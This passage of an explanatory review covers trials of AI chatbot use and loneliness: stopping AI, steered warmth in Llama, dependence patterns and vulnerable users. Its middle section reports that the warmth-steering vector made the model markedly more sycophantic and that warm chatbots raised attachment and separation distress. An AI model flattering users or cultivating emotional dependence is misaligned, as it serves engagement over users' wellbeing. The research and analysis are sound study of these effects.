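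Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). That would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be almost twice as large or close to zero. The table shows the other main results.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of the longer break (SD) | Statistically significant? |
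|---|---|---|
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people interacted with, daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, daily surveys | +0.13 | No (p = 0.08) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.05) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The 14-day group's lead in daily interactions and time spent socialising grew as the break went on. People saw others a little more and felt a little less lonely, but their emotional state and broader psychological well-being didn't change significantly.

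Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed. People described an improvement in 41.5% of the answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and a worse or mixed outcome in 8.8%. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking AI, although only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way. Others said they had spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversations.

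### How solid is the loneliness result?

People knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel more connected. The 14-day group also earned an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the one-day group earned $5.71. This difference probably explains why 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group.

If the extra dropouts in the one-day group were people whose loneliness had fallen, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. To account for the whole effect, these dropouts would need to have finished about 0.85 SD less lonely than similar people who stayed, which is hard to believe. But even a difference of about 0.1 SD would make the result statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the final scores to allow for dropout and got similar estimates.

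The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. When a trial is too small to reliably detect the true effect, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too large, so a repeat might well find an effect smaller than 0.10 SD.

Imperfect compliance, by contrast, makes the measured effect smaller. Among people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% avoided AI completely. The main analysis counted everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied. This *intention-to-treat* analysis preserves the balance between the groups, but including people who used AI anyway dilutes the effect. If those people got no benefit, the effect on those who avoided AI would be about 0.10 / 0.81, or 0.12 SD.

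Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD (p = 0.02). This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered the follow-up, the researchers used a different model, and the implied interval (about −0.30 to −0.03) easily includes a reduction of 0.10 SD. People who had taken the longer break also reported feeling more competent and autonomous, though they hadn't differed in this way when the break ended. That could be a delayed effect, but a single follow-up isn't enough to distinguish it from chance.

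It is also unclear why the reduction in loneliness lasted. At follow-up, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but there was no significant difference in the logs of the 326 people who shared usage data. Some people may have kept up contacts they had renewed during the break. Others may have reported less loneliness because they remembered the experiment as good for them.

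### Years of use mattered, but minutes didn't

Stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (coefficient −0.11, p = 0.02). If account age was measured in SDs, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.21 SD among people whose accounts were one SD older than average and had almost no effect among those whose accounts were one SD newer. Daily time with AI made no difference to the benefit (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.97).

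Of the trial's findings, this one bears most directly on cumulative effects. If AI slowly takes over small requests that people used to make of one another, those who have relied on it for years should notice the greatest change when they stop using it. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines.

People were assigned at random to stop or not, so the benefit among long-standing users is a fair estimate of what stopping does for them. The benefit could be larger for them because of something other than how long they had used the chatbot, since nobody was randomly assigned to open an account three years earlier. For example, early adopters may be more likely to work alone at a computer, and so have more to gain from asking a colleague.

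The lack of a link with daily time is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants estimated their own minutes, which people often get wrong. The trial also excluded anyone below 15 minutes a day, so it couldn't compare regular users with very light ones. Minutes are also a poor guide to what AI has replaced. Someone who spends 20 minutes a day asking AI for advice they used to get from a sister may have replaced more human contact than someone who spends an hour using it for a spreadsheet.

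### How much does this say about companion use?

Most participants in the abstention trial did not use AI mainly for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent purpose, or tied for most frequent, for 84.4% of them. A fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The browser extension blocked all use of AI assistants, so the trial can't separate the effect of losing companionship from the effect of losing help with tasks such as email.

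The results show that chatbot use may displace human contact even when people don't use the chatbot for companionship. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap isn't trying to avoid their neighbour, but may talk to the neighbour less as a result. This makes the panel studies of companion use harder to interpret, because people who often confide in a chatbot may also use it for many practical tasks, and those tasks could cause some of the loneliness that seems to follow companion use. To separate the two effects, researchers could block only emotional conversations for one group and only practical ones for another, if a company agreed to build the filter.

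Someone who depends on a companion might react very differently to losing it. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most attached users. For someone whose only conversation of the day is a nightly one with a character, two weeks without it could bring grief and more loneliness, at least at first. It would be unwise to cut such a person off because the trial found a benefit on average.

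### Starting and stopping measure different things

Stopping and starting chatbot use have equal and opposite effects only if the effects of use appear and disappear equally quickly in the same kinds of people. Otherwise, if an abstention trial finds that stopping makes people 0.10 SD less lonely, it doesn't follow that starting would make them 0.10 SD lonelier.

Suppose that two years of chatbot use affects a person's loneliness in two ways. The reversible effect comes from asking the chatbot questions this week that they would otherwise have asked friends, and it ends soon after they stop. The lasting effect comes from friendships that have lapsed, which a fortnight without a chatbot won't restore. In the table, the reversible effect is assumed to appear at once and stay at 0.10 SD, while the lasting effect builds steadily over the two years.

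| Increase in loneliness (SD) | No lasting effect | Lasting effect of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| True total after two years | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Four-week trial that assigns use to new users | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Two-week trial that stops existing users | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The short trials produce almost the same estimates in both columns, although the total effect is three times as large in one as in the other. Their results would also be close to each other, which could make researchers too confident. An abstention trial measures the reversible part of an effect that took years to develop, and a trial of new users measures only the beginning of the lasting part. An abstention trial would just as easily miss a slow benefit, such as confidence gained from rehearsing difficult conversations, because the person would keep it during the break.

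Stopping can itself affect how people feel. A dependent user may feel worse for two weeks and better after three months, so a short abstention trial would make the chatbot look helpful. Another user may enjoy the novelty of a break from any habit, which would make the chatbot look harmful.

The small trials with Sam and Replika don't contradict the abstention trial. If a chatbot changed loneliness by 0.10 SD, a trial with 183 people would detect it only about one time in five, even if baseline and final loneliness scores had a correlation of 0.8. The small trials also added a few minutes of chat to people's days without changing how they got advice or practical help, so the chatbot had less to displace.

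Zhao and colleagues expect abstention trials to become more important as people who have never used AI become harder to find. Longer breaks would make these trials more informative. If researchers randomly assigned existing users to stop for two weeks, three months or six months, they could see whether loneliness kept falling as people rebuilt their friendships. However, few people would give up AI for six months if they were paid $40 a week, and those who agreed would probably be the ones who need it least.

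## Do warmer chatbots and repeated use have stronger effects?

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues varied how warm a chatbot was and how often people used it. A trial that only compares using a chatbot with not using one can't show whether the effect depends on either. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a second survey about a month later.

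### Setting warmth at five strengths

The researchers call a chatbot *relationship-seeking* if it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things, and tries to build a bond by gradually revealing more about itself and showing that it cares about the user. "Warm" is short for relationship-seeking, and "cool" describes a chatbot that avoids such behaviour.

All participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that researchers can download and alter. As a model like this composes a reply, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. The team trained a *steering vector*, another list of numbers, and added it to the activations at layer 31:

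new activations = old activations + λ × v,

where v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. The training data consisted of 15,896 examples, each with a warm and a cool reply to the same message. The training procedure adjusted v until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cool one more likely. In the trial, λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaved as Meta had released it.

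Written instructions to be warm or cool would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them through conversation. When simulated users asked for less warmth, the warmth scores of instructed models fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while those of steered models changed by less than 0.25 points. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that they perceived more warmth at higher values of λ and that the replies stayed coherent.

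However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects attributed to warmth in this trial may be due to sycophancy.

People were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not receive summaries of their earlier conversations. They picked their subjects from a list of 25. In the policy debates, the chatbot was instructed to argue for each proposal, so these conversations differed from the emotional ones in more than their emotional content. The design has 20 combinations of conditions, with about 100 people in each.

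### Liking more, wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they barely enjoy any more. If chatbots had a similar effect, people would come to want them more even as they enjoyed them less.

To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was *separation distress*. Every Friday, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table shows the average differences between the two warm settings combined and the two cool settings combined, on scales from 0 to 100.

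| Outcome | Warm minus cool | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
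| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Emotional topics increased reliance three times as much as warmth did. But the study measured reliance by asking people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who has been debating NHS reform has less opportunity to say yes, so the choice of questions probably explains part of the difference.

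People rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cool ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of cool ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people getting used to a cool chatbot. A company that compared the two after one conversation would overestimate the advantage of warmth after twenty almost threefold. If the gap kept shrinking at the same rate, it would close after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended too soon to show whether it would.

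Separation distress, meanwhile, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and more steeply with warmer chatbots. This is the main evidence that wanting grew as liking fell, and it is weaker than it sounds because most of the rise came in the final week. Suppose that distress had stayed flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points. A straight line through the four weekly averages would have a slope of

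0.3 × 6.4 = 1.92 points a week,

exactly the reported figure. On the first three Fridays, people were facing a weekend without the chatbot, but on the fourth they were about to lose it for good. They may have felt sadder because of the farewell, without having become any more attached since the week before.

The 6-point difference between warm and cool chatbots comes from random assignment and doesn't depend on this trend, so the trial gives good evidence that warmth makes people sadder to stop. It gives only weak evidence that the sadness builds with use. People can also be sad to stop something because they enjoyed it, which isn't quite the same as craving it. The question about seeking AI company in future is a closer measure of craving, and warmth increased that too, after adjustment for people's answers at the start.

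### Why five doses are better than two

A *dose-response curve* shows how an outcome changes with the dose, here the strength of the steering vector. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

y = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³,

where y is the outcome. If b₁ is positive and b₂ and b₃ are negative, the outcome increases with warmth at first and then falls. Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all followed this pattern. Of the five strengths, λ = 0.5 had the largest effect, and people liked the warmest chatbot less.

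Comparing only two doses can be misleading, as an invented curve shows. If y = 50 + 6λ − 3λ² − 5λ³, the scores are as follows.

| Strength (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment score | 46.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 48.0 |

A trial that compared chatbots at warmth levels −1 and 1 would show that warmth increases attachment by 2 points. Comparing 0 with 1 would show a decrease of 2 points, and comparing −0.5 with 0.5 would show an increase of nearly 5. Each result would be correct for the two chatbots tested, but none would show that attachment peaks between 0 and 1.

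Among the 100 models the team scored, the median one from 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.27 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.39). If the curve applies to commercial chatbots, making the median one slightly warmer would increase attachment, but making it much warmer would not.

The true peak could lie between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, because the trial tested no values in those ranges. The researchers compare the drop at the top of the scale to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, but they didn't test this explanation. The drop might also depend on how convincingly a model acts affectionate. Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading models even in 2025, and a more capable model could perhaps be very affectionate without putting people off.

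### One conversation or twenty

The study included a single-session group to show what repetition adds. In that group, people who talked to a warm chatbot were no more interested in AI company a month later than people who talked to a cool one. In the four-week group, warmth increased that interest by 5.8 points. It also raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points, but had no detectable effect on either in the single-session group.

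These comparisons are fairer than just comparing the two groups' averages, because warm chatbots were assigned at random within each group. But the daily users answered on the last day of their conversations, while the others answered after four weeks without the chatbot. So repetition may have made the effect stronger, or the effect of any conversation may fade within a month.

Other experiments suggest that timing could matter. In a study by Shi and colleagues, people rated the support an AI could offer 0.91 SD higher after discussing an emotional experience with it for five minutes. After the conversation, people who had initially preferred to talk to a human rated AI about as highly as those who preferred AI had rated it before. One conversation can therefore change opinions immediately, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the change might not last. To isolate the effect of repetition,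 researchers could randomly assign people to 1, 5 or 20 conversations and schedule everyone's last one for the same day.

### Would you like to say goodbye?

The trial also included a test that didn't rely on questionnaires. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and gave them a choice between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye gave up some of their own time.

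After four weeks, 43.9% of participants chose to say goodbye, compared with 28.0% after a single session. Both groups chose straight after using the chatbot, so the timing of the choice doesn't explain the gap. Dropouts don't explain it either. If everyone who left the four-week study early had refused to say goodbye, the figure would still have been about 40%. But people weren't randomly assigned to one session or four weeks, and those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be friendlier towards chatbots from the start.

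The 28% gives an idea of how many people say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. But among the four-week participants, those who said goodbye had much higher separation distress (65.6 points) than those who didn't (35.9), so the choice seems to partly reflect attachment.

Testing five strengths of warmth revealed a pattern that a simple comparison of warm and cool chatbots would have missed. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. The researchers suspect that people were curious how such a businesslike program would respond. The curve across all five strengths was clearly significant, but the pooled warm settings did not differ significantly from the pooled cool ones (p = 0.39). Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

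Saying goodbye to a chatbot is only weak evidence of wanting to use it. A stronger test would be to keep the chatbot available after participants are no longer paid and record who comes back.

### Better moods, but not better health

Warm chatbots improved people's mood during emotional conversations by 2.9 points more than cool ones did on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% interval 1.7 to 4.1). That benefit also faded over the month and did not lead to better health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. After four weeks, the difference between warm and cool chatbots was −0.02 SD for emotional health (−0.10 to 0.06) and +0.05 SD for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). The narrower interval given earlier for emotional health, −0.05 to +0.05, comes from another version of the paper. Neither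 interval rules out an effect that develops slowly.

Topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.09 SD worse (−0.17 to −0.02) than people who discussed politics. In the other version, it was 0.06 SD worse.

This may be because the political conversations did good, not because the emotional ones did harm. People who debated politics daily had better emotional health than those who did so only once (by 0.16 SD), while people who had daily emotional conversations were no different from those who had only one (−0.01 SD). The researchers therefore suggest that the downside of emotional conversations was a missed opportunity.

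The benefit of debating politics is probably exaggerated, though. Those two comparisons imply a gap of 0.17 SD between the topics, almost twice the 0.09 SD that the randomised comparison found. The remaining 0.08 SD must come largely from the single-session groups, in which people who had debated politics once apparently ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed their feelings once. A single debate is unlikely to have affected anyone's emotional health a month later, so that difference looks like chance.

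### One more person in every 20

An average can't show whether liking fell and wanting rose in the same people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trend, much as in a growth curve model, and sorted people into four profiles.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Wanting did not rise | 12.7% | 19.1% |

Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.4% of people (23.0% in the other version), which they interpret as showing signs of dependency. But if separate coin tosses decided the direction of each trend, 25% would show this pattern. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%, so if the two were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.425, or 29%, would show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

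Individual trends are also noisy, especially for wanting, which people rated only four times. If a typical rating is off by 10 points, the slope of a line fitted to four ratings is off by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points a week. That is more than twice the average rise, so about a third of people whose distress was actually rising at the average rate would appear to be getting less distressed. Falling liking can also be harmless, since someone whose rating slips from 85 to 80 still likes the chatbot a great deal.

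Noise of this kind affects warm and cool groups alike, so comparing them is more informative than the 23.4% itself. People with warm chatbots had 1.32 times the odds of showing the dependency profile. To make this easier to understand, the researchers converted it into a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

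number needed to harm = 1 / (p₁ − p₀),

where OR is the odds ratio, p₀ is the risk with a cool chatbot and p₁ is the risk with a warm one. Since 23.4% of all participants had the profile, p₀ was probably about 21%. The odds are then 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351, which is a risk of 0.351/1.351, or 26%. The extra risk is 5 percentage points, so one additional person would show the profile for every 20 who used a warm chatbot. The other version of the paper puts the number at 23, an extra risk of about 4.3 points.

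Neither figure is precise. The reported p-value of 0.012 implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.04 to 1.68, so the number needed to harm could be from about 10 to 160. The p-value also comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. For emotional topics, the odds ratio was 1.22 and the number needed to harm was 28. The one-sided p-value for that result was 0.037, but a two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is not statistically significant. The number needed to harm was 12 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with those who had neither.

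The "harm" here is a combination of two trends, and nobody showed that people with this profile were worse off. The figure also doesn't apply to more serious problems. For example, if 1% of people using a cool chatbot would lose control of their use, the same odds ratio would mean one additional case for every 317 people.

### Is the pattern like addiction?

In the AISI talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) presented the findings as addiction-like patterns in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The trial can't show that much, because the researchers set the number of conversations and the pay, so participants had no chance to lose control of their use. They also didn't ask whether participants had tried and failed to cut down. The paper is more careful and suggests that harm may come from heavy use crowding out healthier activities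 rather than from the conversations themselves.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same method, but other trials have tested parts of it. Attachment to AI also rose in the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, though Suh and colleagues note that neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence. That fits the view that attachment can grow without loss of control, at least over a few weeks. Personal conversations also made people more willing to turn to AI in the month-long ChatGPT trial, which matches what Kirk and colleagues found about topics.

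Two trials conflict on whether users feel more understood by a chatbot over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feeling understood declined by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. It rose slightly with the sycophantic chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. The trials' different topics and lengths may explain the conflict, but users may also tire of a chatbot's affection sooner than its agreement. Researchers could test this by varying affection and agreement separately.

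## Which users are more vulnerable?

Chatbots can help some users and harm others, and an average effect may not show this. Researchers therefore look for *moderators*, user characteristics that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect.

### Higher risk or a larger effect?

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to use a companion chatbot or not, and records beforehand who has few friends. The usual analysis is a regression with an *interaction term*:

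y = b₀ + b₁C + b₂F + b₃(C × F) + e,

where y is loneliness at the end, C is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for people without it, and F is 1 for people with few friends and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b₂ shows how much lonelier people with few friends are when nobody has a chatbot. The chatbot's effect is b₁ for people with more friends and b₁ + b₃ for people with few, so b₃ measures the moderation. Readers often mistake b₁ for the average effect, but with this coding it applies only to people with more friends.

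The table shows invented results on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

| | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More friends | 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Few friends, if only their risk differs | 2.8 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Few friends, if the effect differs too | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 |

People with few friends may have a higher risk of loneliness even if chatbot use affects them no differently from anyone else. In that case, they need help with loneliness, but taking away the chatbot would help them no more than it would help others. If chatbot use also increases their loneliness more than other people's, they have the most to gain from using it less. A company that only finds that its loneliest users have few friends can't tell which case applies.

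For rare harms, which users seem more vulnerable also depends on whether researchers report the effect as a ratio or as a number of extra cases. If a chatbot multiplied everyone's risk of losing control of their use by 1.3, the risk might rise from 1% to 1.3% in one group and from 10% to 13% in another. The ratio is the same, but there would be 3 extra cases per 1,000 users in the first group and 30 in the second. The number of extra cases matters more for deciding whom to protect.

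### Why moderators are hard to find

A statistics blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), explains the difficulty with two equal groups. In a trial of N people, the average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the difference between two effects, so it involves four means, each from N/4 people:

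√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, and halving it takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern, with the required total rising from 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 SD to 2,656 for 0.3 SD and 10,624 for 0.15 SD.

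The next table applies this to an average effect of 0.10 SD, the reduction in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. It is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between starting and final loneliness and a target 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups.

| Effects in the two groups (SD) | Difference (SD) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0 | 0.20 | 1,100 |
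| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 4,500 |
| 0.125 and 0.075 | 0.05 | 18,000 |

Detecting the average effect would also take about 1,100 people. If only a tenth of users were vulnerable, each figure in the last column would be 2.8 times as large.

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such an interaction does reach statistical significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size. Small trials will therefore miss most real moderators and exaggerate the ones they find. Testing many possible moderators also adds false positives.

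*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* explains that the sample needed also depends on how the effect differs between groups. The difference is easiest to detect when the effects go in opposite directions. If a chatbot made isolated people 0.10 SD less lonely and everyone else 0.10 SD lonelier, the average effect would be zero, but about 1,100 people would be enough to detect the difference.

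### Self-control and playing time in young gamers

Gaming researchers have followed larger groups. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Among Impulsivity, Self-Control, Gaming Time, and Internet Gaming Disorder*, surveyed 2,238 pupils at six Chinese schools in December 2018 and again a year later. The pupils were 12.6 years old on average at the start. The table shows how well each of three characteristics predicted later symptoms of gaming disorder, after adjusting for earlier symptoms and the other two characteristics.

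| Measured in 2018 | Link with symptoms in 2019 (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | −0.11 | −0.17 to −0.05 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Weekly playing time | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |

Pupils with less self-control later had slightly more symptoms, but those who played more did not. Earlier symptoms also predicted more playing later (0.08). Yu and colleagues suggest that long hours may result from the disorder rather than cause it, and that prevention should strengthen self-control rather than only limit playing time.

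The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The pupils estimated their own hours, and they played for only 3.4 hours a week on average at the start, so the study provides little evidence about very heavy play. The contrast between self-control and impulsivity is also less clear than it seems, because the two were closely related (−0.55) and, without adjustment, predicted later symptoms about equally well (−0.30 and 0.26).

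With only two surveys, the researchers couldn't separate changes within a pupil from stable differences between pupils. They cite another Chinese study that compared the older cross-lagged model with the random-intercept version and concluded that self-control was neither a cause nor a result of gaming disorder.

Self-control is a risk factor in this study, not a moderator, because the researchers didn't test whether an extra hour of play does more harm to pupils with less self-control. They cite their own earlier work, which did test for moderation and found a stronger link between playing time and symptoms among lonelier adolescents. Researchers who study companion use should also measure self-control at the start, since someone who struggles to put down apps in general may struggle to put down a chatbot.

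*Bidirectionality Between Perceived Immediate and Long-Term Benefits and Losses* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same school surveys to study 1,173 pupils who played games. Pupils reported how much good or harm they thought gaming was doing them and would do them in future. Those who thought gaming was helping their mental health or sense of achievement at the time had slightly more symptoms a year later (0.08 and 0.10). Believing that gaming was harming their sleep, schoolwork or family relationships didn't predict fewer symptoms.

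Both positive results are fragile, because their intervals begin just above zero, at 0.01, and the study tested 18 beliefs. If none of the beliefs mattered and the tests were independent, at least two would reach significance 23% of the time. Still, the results are a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof of safety. A user who says a companion chatbot gets them through the evening may be describing a real benefit, an early sign of dependence, or both.

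### Character.AI users with few close contacts

*The Rise of AI Companions*, the survey of Character.AI users, has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* with more detail on isolated users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated conversations totaling 464,687 messages.

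The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. They measured close networks by asking how many relatives and how many friends each person could talk to about private matters. They identified companion use in three ways, and the table shows how each was related to well-being, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure of companion use | Link with well-being | Change in the link with more intensive use | Change with more self-disclosure |
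|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, from a list | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) | −0.38 (−0.63 to −0.14) |
| Users' own descriptions | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.26 to 0.05) |
| Share of donated conversations | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.05) | Not estimated |

All three measures link companion use with lower well-being. The moderators are much less certain, because intensity and self-disclosure made a significant difference only among the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main purpose.

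The links in the first column are adjusted for how intensively people used chatbots. This adjustment matters because the intensity scale partly measures how much people value their chatbots, and people who scored higher on it tended to have higher well-being. When the researchers adjusted for network size instead, the link for main purpose shrank to −0.22 (−0.44 to −0.00).

People with smaller networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and were more willing to confide in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further and reports that intense use among people with small networks was correlated with poor well-being. The figures in the manuscript point the other way. For someone with an average network, each extra SD of intensity went with well-being that was 0.25 higher, and the interaction with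 network size was −0.11. For someone whose network was one SD smaller than average, the link was therefore

0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36,

compared with 0.14 for someone whose network was one SD larger. Intensive use went with higher well-being in both cases, and more strongly among people with few close contacts.

Isolated heavy users were still worse off than most people, because network size was strongly linked to well-being (0.51). In this model, someone with a small network scores 0.15 below average with intensive use and 0.87 below with light use. There is no evidence in the data that heavy use is the reason for isolated heavy users' higher-than-average risk.

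Companion use was also not clearly worse for isolated people. Its interaction with network size was 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.28), and the researchers concluded from an equivalence test with a limit of 0.10 that any moderation was negligible. But the interval extends well beyond 0.10, so the test probably used different units. The study can't rule out a large difference. At the top of the interval, the association between companion use and well-being would be −0.50 for someone whose network was one SD smaller than average and +0.06 for someone whose network was one SD larger.

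Because the researchers surveyed people only once, reverse causation could explain these links. People may turn to a chatbot for company when they feel low, and confide more the worse they feel. Companion use would then be associated with lower well-being, most strongly among those who confide the most. The conversations are consistent with this explanation. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, problems that may well have existed before people started using the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish causality.

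They also found no link between how long participants had used Character.AI and their well-being (0.01, −0.07 to 0.08), although half had used it for over a year. A large cumulative harm might have shown up in this sample, unless the people it affected had already quit.

### Trust, attachment, loneliness and age

In the first version of their paper on the four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues reported that people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it, and that people who tended more strongly to become attached to others ended up lonelier. Neither result shows that trust or attachment changes how chatbot use affects people, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. People who attach easily might have become lonelier anyway. Trust is also hard to separate from dependence, since people may come to trust what they rely on.

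Shi and colleagues found in experiments that AI support was better only for people who had chosen it. These experiments are a proper test of whether choice moderates the effect, but five-minute conversations can't show who benefits or suffers over a year. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, stopping helped people with older accounts more. The estimated difference was about as large as the average effect, and with 625 participants it is probably too high.

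The evidence is mixed on whether people who start out lonelier are more vulnerable. Suh and colleagues cite research on structured mental health chatbots in which anxiety and well-being improved most among people who were lonelier or had less support. Those chatbots follow a treatment plan, so the benefit may not carry over to companion chatbots. The loneliest people also tend to improve the most without any help, because of regression to the mean. If loneliness scores on two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, people who score 2 SD above the mean on the first will average 1.6 SD above it on the second. Testing whether a chatbot helped therefore requires comparing its users with equally lonely people who had no chatbot.

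In Suh and colleagues' study of 114 adults, personal characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in problematic use a year later. These characteristics were age, education, gender, race, household size, mental health, loneliness, impulsivity and earlier AI use. Only age was significant, with older participants reporting more problematic use (0.24).

The researchers rightly call this inconclusive. With 114 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a link between a characteristic and problematic use only if the correlation was about 0.26 or stronger. It had also lost some of the people most relevant to the question. Those who didn't return were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

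Suh and colleagues also tested directly whether the link between frequent use and problematic use differs between users. It seemed to differ for people who used AI to escape their problems, and this interaction was just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.048). When they repeated the analysis with people's rank order instead of their raw scores, the interaction was close to zero (−0.003), so a few extreme scores had probably produced the original result.

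### Could companions widen social inequality?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that researchers should stop asking whether companions are good or bad overall, and asks instead who benefits and who bears the risks. According to the summary in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), people with plenty of friends get someone to practise on, while isolated people get a replacement for human company. Without safeguards, those who most need human support would be the most exposed to harm.

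This could happen even if a chatbot affected everyone in the same way. Suppose companion use makes people 0.10 SD lonelier, and 40% of isolated people take it up but only 10% of well-connected people do. The gap in average loneliness between the two groups would grow by

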